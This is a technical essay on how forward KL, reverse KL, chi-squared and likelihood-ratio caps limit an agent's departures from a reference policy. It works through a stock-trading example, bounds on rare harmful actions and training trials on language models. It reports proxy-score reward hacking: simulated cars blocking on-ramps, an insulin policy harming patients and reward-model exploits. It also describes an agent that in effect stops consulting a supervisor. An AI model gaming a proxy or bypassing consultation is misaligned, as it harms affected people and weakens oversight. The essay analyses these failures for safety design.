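# Forward KL, Reverse KL and Likelihood-Ratio Caps: How Each Limits an Agent's Departures from a Reference Policy

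## The agent, the reference policy and the constraint between them

Forward KL, reverse KL and likelihood-ratio caps measure, and so can limit, how far an artificial agent's behaviour departs from familiar behaviour. A designer needs such a limit when the agent pursues a numerical objective that is probably incomplete. An agent that optimises an incomplete objective strongly may find a way to score well that does serious harm that the objective doesn't measure. The designer can try to write a better objective, or can keep the existing one and limit how far the agent departs from a *reference policy*, a probability distribution over actions that the designer believes to be reasonably safe because it describes what ordinary people or an earlier, familiar system do.

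Developers who fine-tune large language models by reinforcement learning (training in which a numerical reward marks some outputs as better than others) usually keep the new model close to the one they started from. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) describes this as a reasonable attempt to avoid catastrophic policies, even though the agent forgoes the policies that would score best.

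### A trader with an incomplete objective

*New paper*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of an agent that is told to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash. The post announced Jessica Taylor's work on quantilizers, which are agents that pick at random from the best-scoring fraction of what a reference might do.

Suppose this agent has three strategies each month. It can hold an index fund, for an expected profit of 1 percent. It can trade on short-term price movements, for 3.3 percent. Or it can flood the exchange with orders it means to cancel, making prices lurch so that it can trade against them, for 4 percent. The expected profit is the *proxy score*, U. It leaves out the *hidden cost*, c, which is the harm to everybody else if the order flood sets off a crash. We set that harm at 100, in the same units as profit,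 and the hidden cost of the other two strategies at zero.

An agent that simply maximizes U floods the exchange every month, which ordinary traders rarely do. Let the reference policy, ρ, hold the index fund 90 percent of the time, trade on price movements 9 percent of the time and flood the exchange 1 percent of the time. Real traders flood it far less often, but round numbers keep the arithmetic simple. The reference then earns 1.24 on average and causes a hidden cost of 1.

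*when to use quantilization* offers an intuition for why a reference policy should carry little hidden cost, even though nobody has been able to write that cost down. A teacher may forget to mention some possible failures, but ought not to leave out the mistakes that the teacher makes all the time. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) turns a similar idea into a definition. It argues that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the true objective over familiar behaviour, so the two should correlate over the states and actions that a "base policy" visits. In the paper's traffic simulator, average speed is a fair proxy for short commutes as long as the cars drive as people do. When autonomous cars were trained to maximize average speed, they blocked the on-ramps, which human drivers hardly ever do. Motorway traffic then flowed freely while everyone on the ramps waited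 indefinitely.

The correlation requirement does exclude some cases, though, including the trading example. Ordinary traders flood the exchange only one time in a hundred, but a harm of 100 still makes the correlation between profit and profit minus harm negative under the reference policy (about −0.33).

Now let the agent adopt a policy of its own, π, which holds the index fund 45 percent of the time, trades on price movements 45 percent of the time and floods the exchange 10 percent of the time. The *likelihood ratio* t = π(a)/ρ(a) is the number of times more often the agent takes action a than the reference does. Here the three ratios are 0.5, 5 and 10. They link the agent's hidden cost to the reference's, because an average over the agent's actions equals an average over the reference's actions with each one multiplied by its ratio:

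E_π[c] = E_ρ[t · c]

For the trader, this gives an expected harm of 0.01 × 10 × 100 = 10, compared with 1 for the reference. Expected profit has risen by 1.1 and expected harm by 9. Nearly all of the danger comes from how large t is on the few actions where c is large, and a designer who does not know c cannot identify those actions in advance. The proposals therefore differ over which constraint limits how much probability the agent can move onto actions that the reference almost never takes and that could do great harm.

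### The measures, each as a function of the ratio

Most of the candidates are *f-divergences*. Nishiyama and Sason (2020), in *On Relations Between the Relative Entropy and χ²-Divergence, Generalizations and Applications*, define an f-divergence as the average, over the second distribution, of a convex function f of the ratio between the two distributions. With the reference second, this is E_ρ[f(t)]. Since f(1) = 0, the divergence is zero when agent and reference agree. Rényi divergence and max-divergence also depend only on the ratio, but they are not averages of this kind. The table gives each measure and its value for the trader, using natural logarithms.

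| Measure | As a function of t = π/ρ | Value for the trader |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, KL(π‖ρ) | E_ρ[t log t] | 0.643 |
| Forward KL, KL(ρ‖π) | E_ρ[−log t] | 0.456 |
| Chi-squared divergence | E_ρ[(t − 1)²] | 2.475 |
| Total variation | ½ E_ρ[abs(t − 1)] | 0.450 |
| Rényi divergence of order α | log E_ρ[t^α] / (α − 1) | 1.246 at α = 2 |
| Max-divergence | log of the largest t | 2.303 |

Total variation, the easiest of the six to interpret, is the largest difference between the probabilities the two policies give to any one event. Here it is the 45 percentage points that the agent has taken away from the index fund. Van Erven and Harremoës (2012) point out in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* that some authors omit the factor of one half, which would give 0.90 here.

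The order flood contributes 0.81 to the chi-squared divergence and 0.23 to reverse KL, and it alone determines the max-divergence. Its term in forward KL is slightly negative (−0.023), so forward KL is positive in this example only because the agent now holds the index fund half as often as ordinary traders do.

The measures also differ in when they are infinite. If the agent takes an action that the reference never takes, and that action has positive probability in the agent's average, then reverse KL, chi-squared, max-divergence and every Rényi divergence of order 1 or more are infinite, but forward KL can still be finite. Forward KL is infinite if the agent never takes an action that the reference does take, though reverse KL can be finite in that case. Total variation is always finite because it never exceeds 1.

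Rényi divergence equals reverse KL at order 1, log(1 + chi-squared) at order 2 and max-divergence at order infinity. Van Erven and Harremoës prove that it never decreases as the order rises, and the trader's values at these three orders are 0.643, 1.246 and 2.303. A limit on the largest ratio therefore also limits reverse KL. The converse does not hold, and reverse KL can change while the largest ratio stays the same. Suppose the agent drops the index fund and samples from the other two strategies in the reference's own proportions, 90 to 10. The largest ratio is still 10, but reverse KL rises to 2.303, more than three times its earlier value. Whenever a policy is the reference restricted to some set of actions, as this one is, the Rényi divergence is the same at every order.

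### Which direction is "forward"

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is not symmetric. KL(P‖Q) is the average of log(P/Q) over draws from P. From here on, *reverse KL* means KL(π‖ρ), which averages over the agent's actions, and *forward KL* means KL(ρ‖π), which averages over the reference's. These names follow the statistical convention for fitting a model to a fixed distribution, where the "forward" direction averages over the fixed distribution.

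Papers differ in which divergence they call "forward", and the difference is easy to miss. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) calls KL(π‖ρ) the "forward" divergence and KL(ρ‖π) the "reverse", the opposite of the usage here. Checking which distribution the average is taken over is therefore a more reliable way to compare claims across papers than relying on the labels.

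### Penalty, budget and target

A divergence is only a number until a designer builds it into the agent's decision. There are three usual ways to do so.

A *penalty* subtracts the divergence D from the score, and the agent maximizes E_π[U] − β·D. The coefficient β sets the price of departing from the reference. (Brekelmans and colleagues write the coefficient as 1/β, so in their notation a larger β means a weaker constraint.) With reverse KL as the divergence, the best policy has a simple form:

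π(a) is proportional to ρ(a) · exp(U(a)/β)

Each action's weight is its reference probability times a factor that grows exponentially with the action's score. With β = 1, the trader's three weights are 0.9 × e^1 = 2.45, 0.09 × e^3.3 = 2.44 and 0.01 × e^4 = 0.55. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 45, 45 and 10 percent, the policy used above.

Designers usually choose β by trial and error, but a coefficient can sometimes be derived. Laidlaw and colleagues, who penalize the square root of the chi-squared divergence, derive σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy score under the reference policy and r is that score's correlation with the true objective. A correlation of 0.8 gives a coefficient of 0.6σ. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) starts from the same rule. The designer still has to estimate r without observing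 the true objective.

With a *budget*, the agent maximizes its score while keeping the divergence within a set limit. With a *target*, the designer sets an expected score that is good enough, and the agent chooses the policy with the smallest divergence among the usually many that reach it. A target suits a *satisficing* agent, which aims for an adequate result rather than the best one.

With reverse KL, the three forms produce the same set of policies. A budget of 0.643 gives the trader the same policy as β = 1, and so does a target of 2.34 percent expected profit. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) contains a special case of this result in a model of human choice, where the chooser must reach a satisficing threshold but is otherwise as random as possible. This is equivalent to minimizing reverse KL from a uniform reference. The solution is the same exponential formula, with one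 coefficient value for each threshold.

The forms behave differently when circumstances change after the designer has fixed the setting. Suppose the expected profit from flooding the exchange rises from 4 percent to 14 and everything else stays the same. Under the penalty with β = 1, the agent now floods the exchange more than 99.9 percent of the time, because the extra profit easily outweighs the penalty. Under the budget of 0.643, it does so about 26 percent of the time. Under the target of 2.34 percent, it does so about 8 percent of the time, which is less than before, because fewer floods now bring in the required profit. A penalty doesn't cap how far the agent can depart from the reference policy, so its safety depends on how large the proxy score can get.

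The target also has a weakness, because someone must choose it sensibly. With the original profits, an operator who sets a target of 3.9 percent gets an agent that floods the exchange at least 86 percent of the time, because no policy that floods it less often reaches the target. This is true whichever divergence is used.

Not everyone agrees that an agent should minimize the divergence outright. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, design agents that keep the expected totals of several metrics within an acceptable range and use the remaining freedom for safety. One of their criteria is the KL divergence from a default policy, averaged over the agent's own actions and so a form of reverse KL. They advise against letting any such criterion fully determine the choice, because they want to avoid strict optimization.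 They prefer to combine several criteria into a loss and make low-loss actions more probable, arguing that a random choice among adequate actions is very unlikely to be unusual in a harmful way. This holds only if harmful actions are rare among the adequate ones. If the trader chose uniformly among its three strategies, it would flood the exchange one month in three on average.

### Single actions, courses of action and occupancy

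So far the trader has made one choice at a time. A real trader acts repeatedly, so the designer has to decide what the two distributions range over.

The simplest option is to compare *single actions*. In each situation, the agent's probabilities for its next order must stay close to an ordinary trader's. Developers of language models usually do this, and the divergence is easy to compute. But small departures can add up. Laidlaw and colleagues describe a simulator of diabetes patients in which the proxy score counted the price of insulin. The trained policy gave only slightly less insulin than the reference at a typical step, but the patients' glucose levels still ended up far outside the healthy range.

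A stricter option is to compare whole courses of action, such as a month of orders and the market's responses to them. If the market responds to a given order in the same way whoever places it, the ratio for a course of action is the product of the ratios at each step. Suppose that ordinary traders buy or sell with equal probability each minute and the agent always sells. Each sale has a ratio of only 2, but ten in a row have a ratio of 2^10, or 1,024. Ten large sales in a row may start the crash.

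Between these lies the *occupancy measure*, the share of time that a policy spends in each combination of state and action. In the definition that Laidlaw and colleagues use, later steps count for less, through a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) · E_π[ Σ_t γ^t · 1{s_t = s and a_t = a} ]

The bracketed term equals 1 whenever the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t, and 0 otherwise. A constraint on occupancy would have ruled out the insulin policy, because the patients spent their time in states that the reference policy seldom reached. When the agent acts only once, as a chatbot does when training treats its whole reply as one action, constraints on actions and on occupancy are equivalent.

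A limit on whole courses of action also limits occupancy. Running the policy and stopping at a random moment gives a sample from the occupancy measure, so the measure is a coarser record of the same behaviour. Van Erven and Harremoës show that coarsening never increases a Rényi divergence. But the coarser record loses information. It determines the average of any quantity that adds up step by step, but not of one that depends on the order of events. A run of sales is visible in the occupancy measure if the state records how much the agent has sold in the last ten minutes, but may not be if the state records only the current price.

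## How much probability each constraint allows on a rare action

Suppose we record only whether one harmful event A happens, such as the agent flooding the exchange. The reference policy gives A a small probability δ, and the agent's policy gives it probability p. A simple measure of any constraint is the largest p it allows within its budget. This maximum does not depend on the proxy score or the hidden cost, so people who disagree about both can still use it.

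### Why two outcomes are enough

Merging outcomes never increases a Rényi divergence. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz, 2017) states the same result for every f-divergence. So if the full divergence between agent and reference is within the budget, the divergence between records that show only whether A happened is too. This puts an upper limit on p.

A policy can reach this limit by multiplying the reference probability of every action in A by p/δ and that of every other action by (1 − p)/(1 − δ). The likelihood ratio then takes one value inside A and another outside it, so merging the actions into two outcomes does not change the divergence. We can therefore find the largest p by setting the two-outcome divergence equal to the budget.

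The limits also apply to events that an action causes only some of the time, such as a crash that may follow an order flood. Gerchinovitz and colleagues extend the inequality to the average of any quantity between 0 and 1, such as each action's chance of causing a crash. δ and p are then the overall chances of a crash under the two policies. The agent may be unable to reach the limits if no action makes a crash certain.

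### Deriving the limits

For the ratio cap, no merging argument is necessary. Each action satisfies π(a) ≤ ρ(a)/q, and adding this up over the actions in A gives

p ≤ δ/q

For the chi-squared divergence with budget B, the two-outcome version simplifies to (p − δ)²/(δ(1 − δ)). Setting this to at most B and solving for p gives

p ≤ δ + √(B · δ(1 − δ))

For a rare event, the limit therefore shrinks with the square root of δ. If the event is a hundred times rarer, the limit is about ten times smaller.

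For reverse KL, the two-outcome divergence is p log(p/δ) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − δ)). Gerchinovitz and colleagues obtain a simple bound by separating the parts that contain only p. The sum p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p) is never below −log 2, and the remaining terms are at least p log(1/δ). Hence

p ≤ (B + log 2)/log(1/δ)

This estimate slightly overstates the exact limit, which has to be found numerically. The event's rarity matters only through its logarithm, so if the event becomes ten times rarer and the agent keeps giving it the same probability p, reverse KL rises by only about 2.3p.

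A total variation budget limits p − δ directly:

p ≤ δ + B

Even an event that the reference never produces can have probability B. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* prefers KL because any finite reverse KL budget rules out such an event.

For forward KL, the two-outcome divergence is δ log(δ/p) + (1 − δ) log((1 − δ)/(1 − p)). When δ is tiny, the event's own term almost vanishes, and what remains is close to −log(1 − p). This gives

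p ≈ 1 − e^(−B)

Forward KL limits how much probability the agent can take away from all other actions, so the limit on p, the agent's probability of the rare action, barely depends on δ, the reference policy's probability of that action. A small budget can still be protective. With a budget of 0.01 nats (the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural), p can't go much above 1 percent.

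For the trader, flooding the exchange had a reference probability of 1 percent. If the designer sets each budget at exactly the amount that the trader's policy used, these formulas give a maximum flood probability of 10 percent under the ratio cap, 17 percent under chi-squared, 26 percent under reverse KL, 40 percent under forward KL and 46 percent under total variation. The loosest limit is less than five times the strictest, but the gaps become much larger when the event is rarer.

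### A one-in-a-million event

A likelihood-ratio cap of 100 and a KL budget of 4.6 nats are not on the same scale, so a fair comparison requires matching the budgets. One way is to pick a policy the designer wants to allow, then give each constraint the smallest budget that allows that policy.

The benchmark here is the 1% quantilizer, which samples from the best-scoring 1 percent of what the reference does. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) writes the quantilizer's probabilities in closed form. Every action above the score threshold gets its reference probability divided by q, and actions tied at the threshold share the remainder in proportion to their reference probabilities. With q = 0.01 and no ties, the likelihood ratio is 100 on the top 1 percent and zero elsewhere. The matched budgets are:

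- a largest ratio of 100 for the cap
- 0.01 × 100² − 1 = 99 for chi-squared
- log 100 = 4.605 nats for reverse KL
- 0.99 for total variation.

The quantilizer exceeds any finite forward KL budget because it never takes the actions that make up the other 99 percent of the reference's probability. The table uses 4.605 nats for forward KL so that both KL directions have the same budget. The last column assumes that the event causes a loss of 10⁶ units and that nothing else causes harm, so the reference's expected harm is 1.

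| Constraint | Budget | Largest p if δ = 10⁻⁶ | Largest p if δ = 10⁻¹² | Largest expected harm if δ = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio cap | 100 | 0.01% | 0.00000001% | 100 |
| Chi-squared | 99 | 1.0% | 0.001% | 9,951 |
| Reverse KL | 4.605 nats | 38% | 18% | 381,000 |
| Total variation | 0.99 | 99% | 99% | 990,000 |
| Forward KL | 4.605 nats | 99% | 99% | 990,000 |

The reverse KL entries are exact solutions. For the one-in-a-million event, the simple formula gives almost the same answer, (4.605 + 0.693)/13.816 = 38.4 percent. For the rarer event, it gives 19 percent.

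In the reverse KL row, the same 4.605 nats allow two very different policies. The quantilizer makes a whole set of actions, with a combined reference probability of 1 percent, a hundred times more likely. Another policy can make one event 381,000 times more likely and scale everything else down by 38 percent. If the event is a million times rarer under the reference policy, the second policy can still give it about half as much probability as before. With the loss still at 10⁶ units, the reference policy's expected harm falls to a millionth of a unit, but reverse KL still permits about 184,000 units.

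A supporter of reverse KL could reasonably object that the benchmark favours the cap, since a quantilizer's ratio never goes above 100. Suppose the designer instead wants the agent to take some harmless one-in-a-million action 1 percent of the time and otherwise to follow the reference. That policy needs a cap of 10,000, a chi-squared budget of about 100 or a reverse KL budget of 0.082 nats. Each of these lets the probability of an equally rare harmful event rise to exactly 1 percent, so the three constraints protect equally well against that event on this benchmark. The cap does better in the table because the designer there wants to allow many moderate departures from the reference and no extreme ones.

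A designer can also match the constraints by safety level. To hold the one-in-a-million event to 0.01 percent, as the cap of 100 does, the designer would have to reduce the reverse KL budget to about 0.00036 nats. A quantilizer within that budget must keep at least 99.96 percent of the reference's behaviour, which leaves very little room to improve the score.

### Earlier versions in privacy and risk analysis

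Differential privacy also limits how far one distribution can depart from another. It guarantees that adding or removing one person's record barely changes the distribution of an algorithm's output, and its standard form is a ratio cap in both directions. *Rényi Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2017) explains the guarantee in terms of "bad outcomes". Contributing a record can't multiply the probability of the outputs a person worries about by more than a fixed factor.

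Mironov then replaces the cap with a limit on the Rényi divergence D of some order α above 1. With the agent and reference in place of the two output distributions, the corresponding bound is

p ≤ (e^D · δ)^((α − 1)/α)

At order 2 this becomes √((1 + χ²) · δ), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence. For the one-in-a-million event it gives 1 percent, close to the exact 0.995 percent in the example above. With the quantilizer's budget, orders above 2 give limits between 1 percent and the cap's 0.01 percent. As the order approaches 1, the exponent approaches zero and the bound approaches 1, so the formula gives no useful limit for reverse KL, which needs its own derivation. Mironov also notes that the bound is loose when the divergence is close to zero. At order 2 with a budget of zero, the formula still gives a limit of 0.1 percent for a one-in-a-million event, even though the two distributions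 are then identical.

Under a Rényi divergence bound, the factor by which an event's probability can grow depends on its baseline probability. Mironov shows that with a divergence of 0.1 at order 10, an event of probability 0.5 can rise only to 0.586, whereas one of probability 10⁻⁶ can rise to 4.36 × 10⁻⁶, more than four times its original value. A designer must therefore estimate the baseline risk before judging whether the increase is tolerable. A likelihood-ratio cap sets the same maximum factor for every event, so a designer can promise, for example, no more than a hundred times the reference's risk without knowing what that risk is. Under both constraints, the absolute risk still depends on the baseline probability δ.

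Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, study how wrong an estimated probability can be when the model behind it is wrong. Their results apply directly here if we treat the agent as the true model and the reference as the estimated one. They find that their upper bound stops being informative once reverse KL exceeds log(1/δ). This is because a policy that always produces A, while keeping the reference's relative probabilities within A, has a reverse KL of exactly log(1/δ), so any budget that large allows p = 1. For a one-in-a-million event, the threshold is 13.8 nats.

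The bound based on the largest ratio, δ/q, is exact for a designer whose constraint must cover every policy the agent might adopt, because some policy within the cap reaches it (provided that δ/q is no more than 1). Dupuis and colleagues call this bound "much cruder" than their main result, which is true for their problem, where the two distributions are fixed and an analyst can choose the Rényi order that gives the tightest bound.

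Insurers ask a similar question about extreme losses. *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (Birghila, Aigner and Engelke, 2021) studies the largest probability of a loss above some high level x among all models within a set distance, or budget, of a reference model. One distance it uses is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move between outcomes and doesn't use likelihood ratios. With this distance, the worst-case probability falls roughly as the budget divided by x^s, where s is an exponent the analyst chooses when defining the distance. This holds however quickly the reference's own tail falls, provided it falls faster than x^(−s). A Wasserstein budget therefore gives little help to a designer who relies on the reference to make disasters rare, for much the same reason as with total variation. Under f-divergences,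 the worst case depends more on the reference's tail.

### Budgets in use, and what an agent would choose

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* claims that a reverse KL constraint keeps a disastrous outcome very improbable as long as the reference seldom produces it. This is true only if the budget is small enough. A budget of 0.082 nats limits a one-in-a-million event to a probability of 1 percent, which may count as very improbable. But the paper's own experiments with a language model used budgets of 10 and 20 nats for a whole conversation, both more than twice the matched budget of 4.6 nats. At 10 nats the limit for the same event is 76 percent, and at 20 nats there is no limit.

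These figures are the most that each constraint permits, and an agent may give the event far less probability. A score-maximizing agent reaches the limit if its proxy score is 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise. If the event doesn't score well, the agent has no reason to make it more likely. For a reverse KL penalty with coefficient β, the exponential formula gives the score advantage the event needs. If everything except A scores the same and A has a reference probability of one in a million, A must score 9.2β more than the rest to reach 1 percent, and 13.3β more to reach 38 percent.

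Under a total variation budget, an agent needs much less incentive to shift probability onto a rare action. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* proves that, under this budget, only actions that are optimal for the proxy score become more likely than under the reference policy. If one harmful action scores even slightly better than every other action, the agent moves as much probability onto it as the budget allows.

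In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) describe a rare action that a reverse KL budget would permit but that an agent would have little reason to choose. They searched for texts that a reward model (a network trained to score a language model's replies) would rate highly. The language model's own probability of producing the best text they found was about e^(−1339.7), or roughly one in 10^582. They calculate that a policy that produced this text 1 percent of the time, and otherwise behaved like the original model, would have a reverse KL of only 13.35 nats. The likelihood ratio would be about 10^580, far beyond any cap a designer might set. Even a budget of 4.6 nats would let the policy produce the text 0.35 percent of the time. But the policy's average reward would be only about 0.026 higher than the original model's, and Kwa and colleagues point out that an agent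 could gain far more from the same 13.35 nats by favouring high-scoring replies in general.

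## The view that forward KL should be used, to keep what the reference does

Supporters of forward KL want the agent to keep doing the useful things that the reference already does, including those that earn no proxy score. A designer who worries only about rare harm has little reason to choose forward KL, because a budget of 4.605 nats let the one-in-a-million event reach a probability of 99 percent. Supporters usually make their case by calling forward KL "mass-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking". These labels come from a different problem, and only part of their meaning carries over to an agent with a reference policy.

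### Where the labels come from

A mode is a peak of a distribution. Suppose a target distribution has two equal peaks, each a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred at −3 and 3. A statistician has to approximate it with a single bell curve and can choose only the centre and the width. Here are two candidates:

| Approximating curve | Forward KL from the target | Reverse KL from the target |
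|---|---|---|
| Wide: centre 0, standard deviation 3.16 | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| Narrow: centre 3, standard deviation 1 | 8.31 | 0.69 |

Forward KL averages over draws from the target. Half of these fall near −3, where the narrow curve has almost no probability, so the wide curve has a much lower forward KL. The wide curve covers both peaks, but it is highest at 0, where the target has almost no probability. Reverse KL averages over draws from the fitted curve. Draws from the narrow curve almost never fall near the peak it missed, so missing it adds only about log 2 to the reverse KL. The wide curve has a higher reverse KL because many of its draws fall in the empty middle.

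*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) points out that this contrast depends on the fitted model being too simple for its target. A model that can take any shape can match both peaks exactly, which makes both divergences zero. Language models are flexible enough that the bell-curve example is a poor guide to their behavior.

An agent with a reference policy trades divergence against score rather than trying to match a target, and the direction of the KL determines whether the penalty falls mostly on what the agent stops doing (forward) or on what it starts doing (reverse). Suppose the reference does something 10 percent of the time, and the agent drops it and scales up everything else in proportion. Forward KL is then infinite, but reverse KL is only 0.105. Now suppose the agent still does everything the reference does,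 but takes a one-in-a-million action 10 percent of the time. Forward KL is then 0.105, and reverse KL is 1.06.

Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, describe the same asymmetry for a chess program. They chose forward KL because they wanted the program to keep considering every promising move. They regard reverse KL as the right choice for confining a policy to what a trusted reference does.

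### The best policy under a forward KL penalty

Suppose the agent maximizes E_π[U] − β·KL(ρ‖π). Moving a little probability onto action a changes the score at the rate U(a) and reduces the penalty at the rate β·ρ(a)/π(a). At the optimum, the sum of these two rates must be the same for every action, because otherwise the agent could gain by moving probability from one action to another. Calling the common value λ gives

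U(a) + β·ρ(a)/π(a) = λ

and therefore

π(a) = β·ρ(a)/(λ − U(a))

Here λ is the number, greater than the highest score, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. GX-Chen and colleagues prove this result and note that λ has no closed form, so it has to be found numerically.

The formula yields the best argument for forward KL. λ can't exceed the highest score by more than β, since every likelihood ratio would then be below 1 and the probabilities couldn't add up to 1. It follows that

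π(a)/ρ(a) ≥ β/(β + gap)

where the gap is how far the action's score falls below the best score available. This holds however rare the action is. Under a reverse KL penalty, whose best policy has the exponential form given earlier, the corresponding guarantee is e^(−gap/β), which shrinks far faster as the gap grows.

Asking a person before going ahead needs this protection, because a careful assistant does it now and then and a proxy score that counts finished tasks doesn't reward it. Suppose the reference asks 5 percent of the time, going ahead scores 1 point more than asking, and β is 0.1. With a forward KL penalty, the agent still asks about once in 220 times. With a reverse KL penalty and the same coefficient, it asks about once in 420,000 times, so in effect it never consults a supervisor.

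### Whether the direction decides diversity

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the direction of the KL matters less for diversity than is commonly thought. They first point out that under either penalty, the best policy keeps two answers with equal scores in exactly the ratio they had under the reference, whatever the value of β. If the reference prefers one correct proof to another by 15 to 1, so does the best policy, and weakening the penalty doesn't change that ratio.

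Under reverse KL, a small difference in score can also produce a very large difference in probability. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a common value for β. At that value, if two answers are equally likely under the reference and their scores differ by 0.1, the best policy makes the better answer more than 10^43 times as likely as the other. They conclude that the strength of the penalty, the scores and the reference's probabilities matter more than the choice between forward and reverse KL.

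The same example, worked through with the forward KL formula, supports only part of this. The better answer gets 99.5 percent of the probability, so one answer dominates under both directions. But the other answer keeps 0.5 percent, so it would appear about five times in a thousand replies under forward KL and never under reverse KL.

A designer could get the same 0.5 percent from reverse KL by making the coefficient about 19 times larger, but the two penalties would then match only at a gap of 0.1. If the second answer were a full point behind, it would keep 0.05 percent under the original forward KL penalty and a probability of about 10^−23 under the strengthened reverse KL penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues are therefore right about which answers dominate, but the direction of the KL still affects how much probability the other answers keep. For a habit like asking permission, a designer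 may hope only that it survives at a low rate.

Their experiment shows a further problem that neither formula predicts. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to output a random integer that was either 1 or 2, and rewarded both equally. Across a range of coefficients and random seeds, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the original model preferred. The best policy would have kept the original model's ratio between the two numbers, so any run that settled on 2 missed the optimum. Some of the lost diversity must therefore come from the training process. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this loss to maximizing the average score, an effect that a KL penalty can counteract but not remove.

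GX-Chen and colleagues propose raising the reward of good answers that have low probability under the reference, so that the best policy gives every answer above a quality threshold the same probability. With this change, many runs of the same task produced 1 and 2 about equally often.

### Trials that compare the two directions

Developers have compared forward and reverse KL mainly to improve performance, so most trials measure scores and variety, and none of those described here measures hidden harm. Three of the trials described here include numbers for both directions.

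Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, trained Qwen2.5-3B to answer questions using a search engine. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended chat requests, using their modified rewards with each KL direction in turn. Miłosz and colleagues trained a strong chess network that picks its move without searching ahead for 2,000 steps of self-play, with the original network as the reference.

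| Trial | Measure | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Ba | Average accuracy on seven question sets | 42.3% | 36.4% |
| GX-Chen and colleagues | Score from a reward model not used in training | 1.60 ± 0.11 | 1.45 ± 0.10 |
| GX-Chen and colleagues | Average number of distinct kinds of answer | 4.62 ± 0.26 | 4.14 ± 0.23 |
| Miłosz and colleagues | Gain in playing strength (Elo points), best setting of each | 16.6 ± 8.3 | 16.2 ± 8.3 |
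| Miłosz and colleagues | Accuracy on 100,000 chess puzzles (93.85% before training) | 94.87% | 94.83% |

The gap is widest in the search trial, and nearly all of it comes from questions that need several searches. On HotpotQA, a set of such questions, forward KL scored 45.8 percent and reverse KL 36.0. On TriviaQA, which has simpler questions, both scored 62.7. But when Zhang and Ba added a term that moves some probability away from the model's likeliest next words, reverse KL rose to 42.5 percent and the gap disappeared. Forward KL seems to help here by keeping the model's choices more random during training, which a designer can do in other ways. The reference was also a moving average of the agent's own recent versions, so staying close to it doesn't stop the agent from drifting far from where it began.

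The chess trial gives more evidence about rare behaviour. Forward and reverse KL tied on strength and accuracy, and in 1,000 games against the original network the best reverse KL version did slightly better, with 388 wins and 298 losses compared with 361 and 321 for forward KL. Miłosz and colleagues also measured the probability that each network would play an entire winning line if it sampled its moves from its own distribution. This probability was 33 percent higher under forward KL than under reverse KL on the hardest puzzles, and 34 percent higher for checkmates five moves deep. The reverse KL network had fallen below the original on both, from 0.199 to 0.178 on the puzzles and from 0.161 to 0.126 on the checkmates. On short checkmates reverse KL was ahead by 1 to 4 percent. There was only one run of each version, but as the formulas predict, the direction made little difference to the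 network's favourite move and a larger difference to the moves it seldom played.

*The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports a clearer advantage for forward KL. The model trained with forward KL solved problems in several styles, rather than the single style it used with reverse KL. Forward KL also increased the share of problems solved at the first attempt and within several attempts.

Other results favour reverse KL. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) corrects how a reverse KL penalty enters training, so that each word is also penalised for the departures it leads to later. In the paper's main large-model setting on mathematical problems, the model trained with the corrected penalty solved more problems within 16 attempts than the one trained with the usual penalty. Its outputs also stayed more random, and it drifted less from the reference.

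The usual penalty in that comparison was closer to forward KL than its name suggests. GRPO, a popular training method for language models, estimates reverse KL from sampled words with the formula u − log u − 1, where u = ρ/π. The average of this estimate is reverse KL. But when the training software differentiates it at each sampled word, the average result is the gradient of forward KL:

Σ π·(1 − ρ/π)·∇log π = −Σ ρ·∇log π

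The two sides are equal because the probabilities always sum to 1, so ∇log π averages to zero over the agent's own words. Many developers who thought they were penalizing reverse KL have therefore been penalizing forward KL at each word. This makes Yao and colleagues' result some evidence for reverse KL, though their correction changes the treatment of later words as well as the direction of the KL.

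*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes another result in favour of reverse KL. Models forget less of their earlier abilities under reinforcement learning, which minimizes a reverse KL, than under fine-tuning on example answers, which minimizes a forward KL. This is no argument against a forward KL from the reference, because the one in fine-tuning is measured from the new examples. It pulls the model towards covering those at the expense of its old behaviour, while a forward KL from the reference pulls it towards that behaviour. Some of the praise for forward KL needs the same caution. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) calls it the ideal solution, but measures it from a separate target distribution whose peaks the model is supposed to cover.

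### A rare action with the highest score

The formula that protects asking also shows what happens when a rare, harmful action scores best. Suppose that action A has reference probability δ, that it scores G more than everything else, and that all other actions tie. Setting the two sums of rates equal gives the lead A needs to reach probability p:

G = β·[(1 − δ)/(1 − p) − δ/p]

With δ = 10⁻⁶ and p = ½, this is 1.999996β, so a lead of about 2β gives a one-in-a-million action half of the probability. If A were a million times rarer, the required lead would still be about 2β. Under a reverse KL penalty with the same coefficient, the required lead would be 13.8β in the first case and 27.6β in the second.

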